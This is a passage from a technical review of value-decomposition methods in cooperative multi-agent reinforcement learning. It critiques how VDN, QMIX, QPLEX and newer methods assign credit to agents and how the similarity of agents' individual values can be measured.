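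QFIX, the method that *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* proposes, reaches the same range with less machinery. First circulated in 2025 and published in 2026, it takes the joint advantage from VDN or QMIX, multiplies it by one positive weight and adds a bias. The version built on VDN is

Q_tot(h, a) = w(h, a) · (A_1(h_1, a_1) + … + A_n(h_n, a_n)) + b(h)

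The paper's proof that this covers every joint value satisfying IGM sets w, for each joint action, to the required joint advantage divided by the sum of the individual advantages. This works for any individual values that rank the right action first. Under QMIX the order of all of an agent's actions affects the joint value, but here only which action ranks first matters. If the second- and third-ranked actions swapped places, w could adjust to keep the joint value the same.

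QPLEX and QFIX also weaken QMIX's guarantee that an action with a higher individual value never gives a lower joint value, whatever the teammates do. They keep it only for an agent's top-ranked action, and only while the teammates take their own best actions. In the *QTRAN* game, the team still loses 12 when an agent that correctly ranks A first takes A and its partner takes B.

The paper tests QFIX on SMACv2, a later version of SMAC that randomises unit types, with three StarCraft races and teams of five, ten and twenty. QFIX raised the performance of VDN and QMIX to about that of QPLEX or slightly above, and trained more stably than QPLEX. For five agents, the VDN-based version needed about 20,000 mixing parameters, compared with 126,000 to 135,000 for QPLEX.

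These results also bear on the complaint about equal credits. The VDN-based version applies the same weight to every agent's advantage, while another version has a separate weight for each agent. The two performed about equally well, and if anything the single weight was slightly ahead in a couple of scenarios, so separate weights brought no visible benefit on this benchmark. The experiments are weaker evidence about the value of full representation, because the weights were computed from the state and the joint action without the agents' histories. That shortcut preserves IGM but gives up full representation, as it does in common implementations of QPLEX.

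Even when a method can represent the best joint action, training may not find it. In *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that a QPLEX team that already prefers the best joint action still prefers it after training converges, but a team that starts with an inferior one can also stay with it. A QPLEX agent may therefore rank an action first mainly because the team settled on it early.

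### Removing the constraint altogether

Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monotonicity*, let QMIX's mixing weights be negative. The mixing network can then combine the individual values in any way, and nothing in its structure enforces IGM. They point out that with uniformly random exploration, infinitely many sets of individual values fit the payoffs perfectly, including some that lead the agents to the wrong actions.

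According to their main theorem, when agents mostly take the actions they currently rank highest, perfect fits that violate IGM are saddle points, which training leaves, while those that satisfy IGM are stable. The claim about saddle points can't be right as stated. The loss in the proof is a weighted average of squared errors, so it is never negative, and any point where it equals zero is a minimum, not a saddle point.

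The experiments are more persuasive. In the *QTRAN* game with the top payoff raised to 12, the unconstrained network learned every payoff correctly and its agents received 12, while ordinary QMIX's agents received 0. The unconstrained version also did better than QMIX, QPLEX and QTRAN on several SMAC and simulated football tasks. In those tasks, however, it used a different training target and a bonus for exploring new states, so dropping the constraint may not explain the whole margin.

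The perfect fit in the payoff game does not make the individual values easier to interpret. One agent's values were 8.1 for A and −4.3 for B, a gap of 12.4. Switching from A to B lowers the team's payoff by 24 if the partner takes A and raises it by 12 if the partner takes B. The gap matches neither figure, and the method does not require it to.

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) raise a separate doubt about monotonicity in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*. They consider it hard to justify for teams of language models, because the effect of one model's message depends heavily on context and need not be monotonic. *Agent Q-Mix* (2026), however, trains such a team with QMIX's mixing network.

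### Individual values without decomposition

Dec-ADQN, which Bhati, Kadkol and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Asymmetric DQN*, introduce, is the one method here designed to give individual values a definite meaning. It doesn't build the joint value out of individual values at all. During training, a central network U(h, s, a) sees everything and learns the return the team can expect from a joint action if the agents then continue with their current behaviour. Since no mixing function limits U, it can in principle represent any joint value. Each agent separately learns to predict the same training target as U, using only its own history and action. With perfect training, its value is

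Q_i(h_i, a_i) = E[U(h, s, a) | h_i, a_i]

The value is the team's expected return given what this agent has seen and what it does now, averaged over everything it can't see, including its teammates' actions. This is close to the first term of the VDN formula in the previous section. In the game with payoffs of 8, 6, 2 and 0, uniform data would give agent 1 values of 7 and 1, and agent 2 values of 5 and 3. The gaps between each agent's two values, 6 and 2, are the same as in VDN, but the levels are no longer arbitrary.

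Values like these will often be very similar across agents. If three Stalkers can all see the whole fight and usually take their best actions, each should assign roughly the same value to its best action, because all three are estimating the same team return. The values would be nearly identical, and each would still have a clear meaning. But they wouldn't divide the return among the Stalkers, so a reader who wants to know what each one contributed would still have to look at the gaps.

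Even when individual values have a clear meaning, the agents can choose badly. Bhati and colleagues prove that an idealised version, with exact calculations and one agent changing at a time, ends at a policy that no single agent can improve by changing alone. In the *QTRAN* game, both agents taking B is such a policy, because if either switched to A alone, the payoff would fall from 0 to −12. The agents would then correctly value A far below B, even though the best joint action is for both to take A. In practice, all the agents learn at once with neural networks, so this guarantee doesn't apply.

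Dec-ADQN matched or beat VDN, QMIX and QPLEX on all five layouts of OvercookedV2, a game in which agents with a limited view cook and deliver soup together. It was competitive on most of the SMAC-style battles but did worse than the decomposition methods on those that randomise unit types and starting positions. Bhati and colleagues suggest that this happens because each value must average over many more situations that the agent can't tell apart. If so, the values in those battles keep their exact meaning but are less useful for choosing an action, and a reader learns less from them about the agent's current battle.

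## Measuring whether the mixing network tells agents apart

QMIX's mixing network can give each agent a different credit in every state, but it doesn't have to. Two papers from 2022 tested whether trained networks do this, and both concluded that they mostly don't. Anyone with a QMIX team can repeat the tests, but the results are easy to overinterpret, partly because both papers report them on scales that compress quite large differences into a narrow range.

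### Gradient entropy

Zhao and colleagues take an agent's credit, g_i = ∂Q_tot/∂Q_i, as a measure of its influence, and calculate how evenly the total credit divides among the team. For one state and one joint action, the procedure is:

1. Compute every agent's credit, g_1, …, g_n.
2. Divide each credit by the total to get a share, p_i = g_i / (g_1 + … + g_n). The shares make sense because QMIX's credits are never negative.
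3. Compute the normalised gradient entropy, H = −(p_1 log p_1 + … + p_n log p_n) / log n.

Entropy is a standard measure of how evenly a total is divided. Dividing it by log n, its largest possible value, keeps H between 0 and 1 for teams of any size. H is 1 when all agents have equal credit and 0 when one agent has all of it.

Zhao and colleagues trained QMIX with five random seeds on two grid games and a set of SMAC battles. In Lumberjacks, agents cut down trees, and each tree falls only when enough agents stand in its square. In TrafficJunction10, ten cars have to cross a junction without colliding. The scores stayed close to 1 in all tasks, except early in training, when the agents act largely at random. The median over all of training was 0.997 in Lumberjacks and 0.975 in TrafficJunction10. On the SMAC maps 3s5z, MMM2 and 27m_vs_30m, it was 0.984, 0.988 and 0.995.

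### How uneven credits can be at a score of 0.98

A score of 0.98 sounds like near-perfect equality, but some invented teams show how much inequality it allows.

| Team | How the credits differ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 agents | One has twice the other's credit | 0.918 |
| 3 agents | Shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.937 |
| 10 agents | Half have twice the credit of the rest | 0.975 |
| 27 agents | Nine have three times the credit of the rest | 0.955 |
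| 27 agents | One has twice the credit of the rest | 0.996 |

Zhao and colleagues plot their curves on an axis from 0.9 to 1, so all five of these teams would appear on the graph, and a reader would probably conclude that the credits within each team are nearly equal.

The reason is that the score falls only with the square of the inequality. If c is the standard deviation of the credits divided by their mean, then for moderately uneven credits

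H ≈ 1 − c² / (2 ln n)

Reversing this calculation converts a published score back into a spread of credits. The paper's appendix gives scores for eight SMAC maps, and the last column of the next table lists the spread corresponding to each median.

| Map | The team's units | 5th percentile of scores | Median score | Spread of credits at the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m | 5 Marines | 0.975 | 0.993 | 15% |
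| 10m_vs_11m | 10 Marines | 0.984 | 0.994 | 17% |
| 27m_vs_30m | 27 Marines | 0.987 | 0.995 | 18% |
| MMM2 | 10 units of three types | 0.961 | 0.988 | 24% |
| 3s_vs_5z | 3 Stalkers | 0.870 | 0.972 | 25% |
| 3s5z | 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | 0.941 | 0.984 | 26% |
| 2s3z | 2 Stalkers, 3 Zealots | 0.924 | 0.977 | 27% |
| bane_vs_bane | 20 Zerglings, 4 Banelings | 0.917 | 0.983 | 33% |

If the credits are roughly normally distributed, a spread of 26 per cent among eight agents means that the agent with the most credit typically has about twice as much as the agent with the least. On 3s_vs_5z, a quarter of the recorded scores were 0.940 or lower. A score of 0.940 means the credit is about as uneven as shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

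By the calculation in the previous section, an untrained network with random initial weights would give a spread of roughly 14 to 16 per cent in teams of these sizes. The spreads on the three all-Marine maps are close to that, so the critics may well be right that the mixing network learned little about telling agents apart on those maps. The spreads on the four maps with mixed units are all clearly higher, as one would expect if the network had learned to treat different units differently.

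This comparison is only suggestive. If half of the 32 hidden units were on the flat part of the ELU function, random weights would give a spread of more than 20 per cent without any learning. The match on the Marine maps could also be a coincidence, since the scores were lower during early exploration and the credits therefore moved from their starting values.

Gradient entropy also ignores which agent has which share of the credit. Suppose one network gives two agents credits of 3 and 1 in every state, and another gives them 3 and 1 in half the states and 1 and 3 in the other half. Both score 0.81 throughout, although only the second changes its weighting with the situation. Recording each agent's average credit alongside the entropy would separate the two cases. At least in the grid games, each recorded score is also an average over a batch of play, which can hide a few decisive moments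 with very uneven credits. Finally, rescaling one agent's values changes its credit, so the two-agent team from the previous section would score 0.81, 1 or 0.59 depending on the version, even though its decisions are the same in each.

### Forcing the credits to be equal

The second test by Zhao and colleagues avoids the problem of reading a scale. They built a version of QMIX that can't give agents different credits and checked whether it played any worse. This version, QMIX-simple, adds up the individual values before they enter the mixing network:

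Q_tot = w_2 · ELU(w_1 · (Q_1 + … + Q_n) + b_1) + b_2

Here w_1 and w_2 are single non-negative numbers, whereas QMIX uses tables of weights. As in QMIX, hypernetworks compute the weights and biases from the state. Each agent's credit is w_2 · ELU′(z) · w_1, where z is the input to the ELU function. All agents therefore get equal credit in any given state, but the amount can change from state to state, whereas in VDN it is fixed.

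QMIX-simple performed about as well as QMIX in both grid games and on 27m_vs_30m. It did better on MMM2. It did slightly worse on 3s5z, which the paper attributes to its having fewer parameters. These results are stronger evidence than the entropy scores because they show that the team didn't need whatever differences there were between QMIX's credits.

The result also helps explain why QMIX usually beats VDN on SMAC. Rashid and colleagues tested VDN-S, which adds a state-dependent bias to VDN's sum, leaving every credit at 1. On 3s5z and MMM2, VDN-S did better than VDN but worse than QMIX. QMIX-simple also gives equal credits, but it nearly matched QMIX on 3s5z and beat it on MMM2. If the two papers' results are comparable, much of QMIX's advantage on these maps comes from adjusting the scale of the whole team's values to the state, and little comes from distinguishing between agents.

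However, win rates are only indirect evidence of what a network has learned. As the previous section noted, QMIX performs worse when its mixing weights ignore the state. That version can represent everything VDN-S can, yet it did very badly on 3s5z, so performance depends on how easily a network trains as well as on what it can represent. QMIX-simple might lose performance by treating the agents alike and regain it by being easier to train, and the win rate would not show either effect.

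### Shuffling the agents

Liu and colleagues call credit assignment ambiguous if the credits don't depend on which agent is which. To create a baseline with that property, they shuffled the agents' individual values before feeding them to the mixing network, using a new random order at every training epoch. If three agents have values of 5, 2 and 7, the network might receive 7, 5, 2 in one epoch and 2, 7, 5 in the next.

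Shuffling changes which agent each column of the weight table W1 applies to from one epoch to the next. Any difference between the columns then only adds noise to the joint value, so training should push them towards equality. If they became exactly equal, every hidden unit would depend only on the sum of the individual values, and the shuffled network would be QMIX-simple with 32 hidden units instead of one. Shuffling also removes no parameters, so the test avoids the complication that Zhao and colleagues had with the smaller network.

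Liu and colleagues ran the test on 2c_vs_64zg and 3s5z_vs_3s6z, and the shuffled version performed on a par with ordinary QMIX on both. They then compared the credits directly:

1. Let three trained teams (ordinary QMIX, shuffled QMIX and QMIX with the paper's own training penalty for indistinct credits) play ten episodes each, and pool the 30 episodes.
2. At every time step, compute the credits that each of the three mixing networks assigns.
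3. Turn each set of credits into a distribution with the softmax function, d_i = e^(g_i) / (e^(g_1) + … + e^(g_n)).
4. For each pair of networks, average the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their distributions over all time steps. This measures how far one distribution departs from another, and it is 0 when they are identical.

QMIX's credit distributions were similar to those of its shuffled version. The paper infers that QMIX is insensitive to the agents' identities.

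The choice of maps weakens the performance half of this test. On 2c_vs_64zg, the team is two Colossi, units of the same type that differ only in position and health, so equal credits may be right. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, the units do differ, but QMIX's results are noisy. In the paper's main experiments, its win rate on that map late in training averaged 0.38, with a standard deviation of 0.34 across five runs. If the shuffled version varies as much, the standard error of the difference is about 0.2, so the test could miss a drop of 20 percentage points in win rate.

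The KL comparison has a different problem because the softmax shrinks differences between small credits. Credits of 0.1 and 0.3 become 0.45 and 0.55, although the second agent has three times the credit of the first. If a second network gives the same two agents 0.3 and 0.1, the KL divergence between the networks is only 0.02, even though they rank the agents in opposite order. Dividing each credit by the total instead, as Zhao and colleagues do, gives shares of 0.25 and 0.75 in the first network and 0.75 and 0.25 in the second, and the divergence is 0.55.

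The shrinkage depends on the overall size of the credits. Credits of 1 and 3 have the same ratio as before, but the softmax turns them into 0.12 and 0.88. A network with larger credits will therefore seem to distinguish more between agents even if the ratios are the same, which could explain some of the difference between QMIX and the penalised version.

A small divergence also needs a baseline. The obvious one would be the divergence between two ordinary QMIX runs with different random seeds, but the comparison covered only the three methods. If two ordinary runs differed as much as QMIX differed from its shuffled version, the test would not have distinguished QMIX from a network that ignores agent identity. If they differed much less, QMIX would have learned something consistent about the agents.

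Liu and colleagues also built a small game, Turn, in which it is clearer which agent deserves more credit. Two agents take turns to eat apples of their own colour. The agent whose turn it is earns the team 10 points for eating its apple, while the other is trapped by fences and loses the team a point if it tries to move. A sensible division of credit would presumably alternate between the agents. In one plotted episode, QMIX's credits were sometimes unclear and in places favoured the trapped agent. This is better evidence of a fault than the SMAC results, because the rules set whose turn it is. But it is only one episode, and the trapped agent can still affect the team's score by trying to move.

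### Whether the battles need distinct credits

If QMIX plays no worse with equal credits, training may be failing to find useful distinctions between agents, or these tasks may not reward such distinctions. The critics favour the first explanation, but VDN's performance points towards the second.

On several maps, VDN does as well as QMIX even though it gives every agent equal credit. *QR-MIX* (2020) reports median win rates of 70 per cent for VDN and 69 for QMIX on 5m_vs_6m, and 91 and 88 on 3s_vs_5z. The 3s_vs_5z result is particularly informative because that map had the lowest 5th-percentile score of any task that Zhao and colleagues measured, so QMIX's mixing network evidently gave the three Stalkers different credits for part of the time. QMIX gained no visible advantage from doing so.

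QMIX does better than VDN on other maps, and Rashid and colleagues chose 3s5z, 2c_vs_64zg and MMM2 for their analysis because the gap was large. But some of that gap may come from the settings used. *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that after tuning, all the value-based methods it tested performed well on SMAC's harder scenarios, where earlier papers had found VDN and QMIX weak.

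The original SMAC maps may also be too predictable to be a good test. *SMACv2* (2022), which introduces the newer benchmark, notes that leading methods already did well on every original scenario and that those scenarios lacked randomness. When a battle goes much the same way each time, an agent can learn a fixed role, and the mixing network depends less on the state to identify which unit matters at that moment. In the new version, even strong methods have room to improve, and an open-loop policy, which acts without reacting to events, can't learn to play any of the maps well.

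Measuring gradient entropy on the randomised battles of SMACv2 would therefore be a more demanding test, because the unit types change between episodes and a network couldn't rely on one fixed ranking of the agents. The QFIX experiments in the previous section suggest that distinct credits may not help much even there, at least for that method.

### What later experiments add

The closest recent test of what the mixing network uses comes from Marchesini, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Stateful Value Factorization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They replaced the state that the hypernetworks receive with either random noise or zeros. With zeros, the mixing weights can still give one agent more credit than another, but they are the same in every state of the battle. They ran each method ten times on SMACLite, a lighter imitation of SMAC in which a return of 20 means that the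 team always wins.

| Input in place of the state | 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 7sz | 5s10z | 5s10z, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (true state) | 16.0 | 16.7 | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| Random noise | 12.4 | 12.7 | 9.2 | 14.5 |
| Zeros | 11.4 | 12.0 | 8.0 | 14.7 |

The first three columns suggest that QMIX depends heavily on the state, but the last column shows that most of the performance loss on 5s10z disappeared once the researchers chose new settings for the altered versions. After tuning, QPLEX even did better without the state, with a return of 18.3 for zeros against 16.2 for the true state. The researchers suggest that noise in the mixing network may help by increasing exploration.

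Marchesini and colleagues tuned on only one map. Removing the state also removes the state-dependent biases, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the credits. Still, its results are consistent with those from QMIX-simple. On 5s10z at least, a QMIX team can play nearly as well when its mixing weights carry no information about which agent matters at the moment.

It also shows that an untuned comparison can badly mislead, since the first three columns alone would have led the researchers to the opposite conclusion. This error is less of a threat to the 2022 papers, because QMIX-simple and the shuffled network kept up with ordinary QMIX even though settings chosen for ordinary QMIX put altered versions at a disadvantage. The greater risk in those papers is that better settings would have improved ordinary QMIX more than the altered versions.

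Some later work, however, is compatible with the view that QMIX misses useful distinctions between agents. *QLLM* replaces the learned mixing network with a fixed formula that a language model writes for the task. In a football scenario, for example, the formula gives high credit to a player who has the ball near the goal. The paper reports better results than QMIX on four benchmarks, including on 3s_vs_5z and 2c_vs_64zg. But the formula also removes the need to train a mixing network, and the paper attributes part of the gain to faster learning early on. A fixed formula with equal weights would have been the natural control. *QLLM* also does not measure the credits that QMIX assigns.

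Lu and Peng (2023), in *An Improved QMIX Network Based on Gradient Entropy Regularization*, also use gradient entropy, both to measure how well credit distinguishes agents and as a training penalty. Their use of it doesn't show that it measures the right thing, so the case against QMIX's credits still rests mainly on the two original papers.

### Equal credits and unequal contributions

All these tests concern credits, which may reveal little about what agents contribute. For example, VDN's gradient entropy is always exactly 1, even in the four-payoff game from the section on VDN, where one agent's choice matters three times as much to the team as the other's.

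Measuring contributions requires going back to the environment. Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL*, do this by averaging the difference reward described in the section on VDN, and call the result Agent Importance. At each time step of an evaluation, they copy the environment once for every agent. In agent i's copy, that agent does nothing while its teammates act as they actually did. The agent's importance is the average loss of team reward:

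importance of agent i = average over time steps of (r − r_without_i)

In the foraging example from the first section, a level-3 item needs both a level-2 and a level-1 agent. If the item is worth 3 points, each agent has an importance of 3 for the step in which they collect it. These values add up to 6, twice the actual reward, so they aren't shares of it. But they correctly show that the weaker agent was as necessary as the stronger one.

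Mahjoub and colleagues compared Agent Importance with the Shapley value, a game-theory measure that averages what a member adds to every possible sub-team, for VDN teams in foraging and in a warehouse game. The two were strongly correlated, and Agent Importance took far less computation. It also tracked the agents' true individual rewards in environments that provide them. Its main weakness is that it counts only the current step's reward. A Stalker that retreats now so its team can win later would get no credit for the retreat.

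The same paper gives a reason not to treat similarity as a fault in itself. In foraging, it compared two algorithms outside the value-decomposition family, and the one that performed better had more equal contributions. Teams without parameter sharing had more variable contributions and performed worse. These results count against the view that a good team must have clearly unequal members, though they don't show that equality causes good teamwork. In a foraging task where most items need several agents, nearly equal contributions may mean that every agent is helping.

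## Measuring how alike individual values are, and finding the cause

Credits affect an agent only during training. After training, the agent chooses its actions from its individual values alone, so checking whether a team's agents are too alike for each one's decisions to be interpreted requires comparing those values directly. Standard similarity measures can give a badly wrong answer when applied to them.

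### Why raw values look alike

In the additive game from the section on VDN, the team earns 8, 6, 2 or 0. Suppose we add 100 to every reward. The best choices stay the same, and so do the action gaps, which are 6 for A and 2 for B. But if the agents split the average reward equally, VDN's values for A and B change from (5, −1) and (3, 1) to (55, 49) and (53, 51). Their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, rises from 0.87 to above 0.999.

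High common levels are normal in practice. In a SMAC battle that the team usually wins, the expected return is high whatever one unit does at the next step, so most of each value does not depend on the unit's action.

Subtracting each agent's average over its actions removes the level and leaves (3, −3) and (1, −1). The cosine similarity of these is exactly 1, because it ignores size and both agents prefer A. Correlation has the same flaw. A distance that takes account of size works better:

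D = ‖c_1 − c_2‖ / (‖c_1‖ + ‖c_2‖)

Here c_i is agent i's list of values after the subtraction, and ‖c‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared values in a list c. D is 0 when the two lists are identical. It is 1 when the agents have opposite preferences or when only one of them is indifferent. In this game D is 0.5, with or without the extra 100.

### A procedure for comparing values

1. Train the team several times with different random seeds.
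2. From each trained team's play, collect a few thousand moments, including some that follow random actions, so that the sample isn't limited to situations the team prefers.
3. At each moment, compute every agent's values from its own history. Then give all the agents the same history, changing only the agent label or the network, and compute the values again.
4. Keep the actions that are available to both agents in a pair, and subtract each agent's average over them.
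5. For each pair, record whether the agents rank the same action first, how well the rest of their rankings agree, the gap between each agent's best two actions, and D.
6. Average these scores within each run, and report how much they vary between runs.

The two comparisons in step 3 can give very different results, because agents given their own histories may differ only in what they see, while any difference between agents given the same history must come from the label or the network. If all agents share one network without labels, the same-history comparison gives D = 0 by construction. Sunehag and colleagues call such a team agent-invariant, meaning that if two agents swap histories, they also swap actions. The same-history comparison is less reliable for agents with separate networks, because one agent's network may never have been trained on a history like its teammate's, and its values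 for that history may be nearly arbitrary.

The rankings in step 5 also work for QMIX, but the gaps and D should come from changes in the joint value, because the scale of each agent's own values is arbitrary.

Averages over runs should use the scores rather than the values. Suppose one of two Stalkers always lures the enemy while the other shoots, but chance decides which does which in each run. Averaging each Stalker's values over many runs would mix the two roles and make the agents look alike, although they differ in every run. D between two late checkpoints of the same agent is a useful baseline because it measures how large a difference training noise alone can produce.

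### What researchers have measured

A brief search found no study that directly measures near-identical individual values in VDN and QMIX teams. The closest work is the study of role diversity by Hu and colleagues, who trained VDN agents with separate networks and compared them in three ways. They divided the absolute difference between two agents' values by the largest value in the team. They compared how often each agent chose each action over a stretch of the battle, using a symmetric form of KL divergence. They also measured the share of the agents' fields of view that overlapped. The table gives the results for four battles where all allied units are the same type.

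| Battle | Difference in highest values | Difference in actions | Overlap of views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Marines against 4 Zealots | 0.06 | 19.3 | 0.31 |
| 3 Stalkers against 5 Zealots | 0.09 | 18.7 | 0.21 |
| 4 Marines against 5 Marines | 0.13 | 9.1 | 0.47 |
| 4 Marines against 3 Zealots | 0.25 | 12.1 | 0.35 |

The two teams with the most similar values had the most different actions. This pattern weakens when Hu and colleagues group the actions into types such as moving and attacking, and it comes from only four battles. Still, it is evidence against treating similar values as a sign of similar behaviour. In battles with four different types of unit, the difference in values was above 0.5.

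All these value differences depend on levels, which VDN's loss leaves partly undetermined. In the additive game, the agents' highest values are 5 and 3 under the equal split, so this measure gives 0.4. Under another split that fits the rewards equally well, they are 2 and 6, and the measure gives 0.67. Adding 100 to every reward changes it to 0.04. The decisions and the gaps are the same in all three cases. The figures for the StarCraft battles may therefore partly reflect how the separate networks happened to divide the team's value and how high that value was.

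In *Adaptive Value Decomposition with Greedy Marginal Contribution Computation*, Liu, Xing and colleagues (2023) plotted the variance of individual values across agents during training. Unlike in VDN and QMIX, each agent's value in their method also depends on the actions of the teammates it can see. They examined a moment in a lifting task when three agents stand next to a cargo, ready to lift it. At least two must lift together, and the team loses 0.3 points if an agent lifts alone. For each agent, they took the value of its best action, assuming the others cooperate. The variance of these values rose early in training and then fell.

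The paper treats this fall as a success because the agents had come to agree on what cooperation was worth, though VDN's critics would presumably call the same result homogeneity. The paper's interpretation seems right for this moment, when the three agents are in nearly the same position. Its derivation also assumes that agents who earn a reward together share it equally, so the method should produce similar values.

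### Possible causes and how to separate them

If the procedure finds that a team's values are alike, the next step is to find out why. Several causes would look the same in a single trained team, so telling them apart requires changing one thing and measuring again.

| Possible cause | What to change | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared parameters | Compare one network without labels, one with labels, and separate networks | Same-history values separate once the agents have labels or their own networks |
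| Similar observations | Shorten the agents' range of sight | Own-history values separate while same-history values stay alike |
| A symmetric task | Make one agent's actions matter more | Values separate without any change to the networks |
| Idle agents | Make one agent do nothing | The team's return hardly falls |
| Neurons that stop learning | Repair them in some runs, and equally many random neurons in others | Values separate only after the targeted repair |

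### Parameter sharing

In the additive game, sharing a network can by itself make the agents' values alike. If both agents use one network with no labels and nothing to observe, they must have the same values. The best fit to the original rewards is then 4 for A and 0 for B, which gives each agent a gap of 4, halfway between the correct gaps of 6 and 2. Both agents still choose A, so the team loses nothing, but someone reading the values would wrongly conclude that the two agents' choices matter equally.

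In the second game, agent 2 should prefer B, and the rewards are 6 for AA, 8 for AB, 0 for BA and 2 for BB. The best shared values are 3 for A and 1 for B, so both agents choose A and the team earns 6 instead of 8. With labels, the network could fit both games exactly, and agent 2 would choose B in this one. Without them, the average squared error never falls below 2 in the first game and 8 in the second, so a training error that stays high can be a sign of this problem.

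Labels let a network treat agents differently, but the network may still learn to ignore the labels. In Sunehag and colleagues' experiments, adding labels helped in a game called Switch, where two agents must pass each other in a narrow corridor. If both always push forward or both always back off, neither gets through.

With five agents, a shared network learns from five times as much experience as each separate network, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of sharing. Agents with separate networks may differ partly because they have learned less. Hu and colleagues derive an error bound for a simplified case where each agent learns independently from its own reward. In this bound, sharing reduces the error from limited data but adds an error that depends on how far the agents' ideal values are from the shared ones.

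A control used in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) could avoid part of this problem. To test whether sharing one network causes the failures it describes, the paper divides the agents into ten random groups. It doesn't study value decomposition, but the same design would work for VDN or QMIX if each group had its own network. If the groups were the same size, each network would learn from about the same amount of data. If sharing makes values alike, agents in the same group should have more similar values than agents in different groups. Random assignment would rule out most other explanations for that difference.

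There is better evidence on whether sharing affects performance. Hu and colleagues trained VDN teams with shared and separate networks and recorded how much reward each gained after the early phase of training. With three Stalkers against four Zealots, the team with separate networks gained 4.5 points and the team with shared networks gained 1.2. With four Marines against four Zealots, the gains were 12.7 and 8.4. The team with shared networks did better with four Marines against five Marines, gaining 6.1 points against 4.4. Each of these teams has only one type of unit, so identical units can still benefit from separate networks. But Hu and colleagues measured the diversity of values only in teams with separate networks, so their results don't show whether sharing made the values more alike.

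### Similar observations and symmetric tasks

Agents with different networks or labels can still have similar values because they see much the same battle. Testing this requires changing how far the agents can see. Hu and colleagues did this with VDN, but they recorded only the reward, not how similar the agents' values were. With three Stalkers against five Zealots, the final reward was 17.5 at a sight range of 6, 16.4 at the standard range of 9 and 12.1 at 18. With four Marines against five Marines, the reward rose slightly with range, from 10.4 to 11.1.

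So a longer range can make a team perform worse, even though each agent has more information. This may be because the agents' inputs become more alike, or because each network has more to learn when its inputs contain more information. Measuring D at each range would help separate these explanations.

Symmetry in the task can make identical values correct, as in the *QTRAN* game. To test whether symmetry is the cause, a researcher can break it and train the same architecture again. Checkers is already asymmetric, with a tenfold difference between the agents' rewards. If the two agents' gaps remained equal there, the architecture would be a more likely cause.

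### Idle agents

A lazy agent's action gaps will all be close to zero if nothing it does seems to matter. But if its actions seem to do harm, like the weak footballer's shots, it may value standing still well above every other action.

VDN reduces the lazy agent problem but doesn't remove it. In a version of Fetch where a single corridor connects the two sides of the map, Sunehag and colleagues found a lazy agent in VDN teams with separate networks. VDN with shared weights and role labels learned the same task perfectly. Giving agents separate networks to make them more distinct can therefore produce an agent that does nothing.

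The similarity score may not show this. If one agent is active and the other is indifferent, D is close to 1, which looks like healthy specialisation. Two idle agents may look alike, or differ only because of noise in their tiny gaps. Looking at the size of the gaps helps, but extending the Agent Importance test from one step to a whole episode is a more direct check, because it also counts actions whose benefits come later.

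### Neurons that stop learning

*The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Value Factorization* (Qin, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports that a growing number of neurons in the mixing network become inactive during training, across several environments and algorithms, and that learning suffers. But inactive neurons aren't always harmful. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which studies single agents, reports that removing them during training on simulated movement tasks did not affect performance.

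Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Stagnant Neuron*, identify a separate problem in which neurons may still be active but their weights barely change. They divide the size of each neuron's gradient by the size of its incoming weights, average this ratio over time, and call a neuron stagnant if the result is below a quarter of its layer's average. In QMIX, QPLEX and a third method, stagnant neurons were concentrated in the mixing network. They also appeared when agents learned only one task, 3s_vs_5z.

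To test whether stagnant neurons are harmful, Liu, Gao and colleagues created them artificially in a payoff game by altering the gradients without changing the network's output. The more they created, the worse the network approximated the payoffs. Their repair method, KNIFE, replaces a stagnant neuron with a frozen copy, a new neuron that can learn, and a frozen neuron that cancels the new one's initial output. The joint value therefore stays the same at the moment of repair. The repaired teams then won more often in several series of changing StarCraft tasks.

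Both papers on value decomposition base their arguments on how well teams learn, so it is still unclear whether such neurons make agents alike. In principle, they could either keep agents alike or preserve their differences. The training signal reaches each agent's network through the mixing network, so if much of the mixing network shut down early, the agents might keep the small, nearly random gaps they started with. If it stopped learning late, it could preserve differences the agents had already learned. KNIFE would make a good control because applying it doesn't change the joint value, so any separation that followed would have to come from further learning.

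### Adding diversity on purpose

Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Celebrating Diversity in Shared Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, start from the view that agents with shared parameters tend to act alike when they see similar things. Their method, CDS, gives each agent a value with two parts:

Q_i(h_i, a_i) = Q_shared(h_i, a_i) + Q_own,i(h_i, a_i)

All agents use the same network for the shared part, and each agent has its own network for the other part, Q_own,i. A penalty on the absolute value of Q_own,i encourages agents to rely on the shared part unless they have a reason to differ. CDS combines the individual values with QPLEX, so its results don't directly test VDN or QMIX.

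CDS also adds a bonus to the team's reward when an agent's history makes it easier to tell which agent it is. One part of the bonus rewards differences in action preferences. CDS gives every agent's network the same history, turns the resulting values into probabilities with the softmax function, and rewards an agent when its probabilities differ from the average across agents. This is close to the same-history comparison above, except that the softmax removes any difference in the overall level of the values. The other part encourages agents to reach observations that are more typical of them than of their teammates.

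The paper shows how the two parts of the value work in a game called Pac-Men, where four agents start in a central room and collect dots from four outer rooms, which they reach by paths of different lengths. At each location, Li and colleagues compare how much the agent's own part varies across actions with how much the shared part does. The agent's own part has more influence in the central room and on the paths, where the agents have to split up, and less in the outer rooms, where they all do the same job. Overall levels do not affect this measure, so it is a better guide to decisions than a comparison of raw values.

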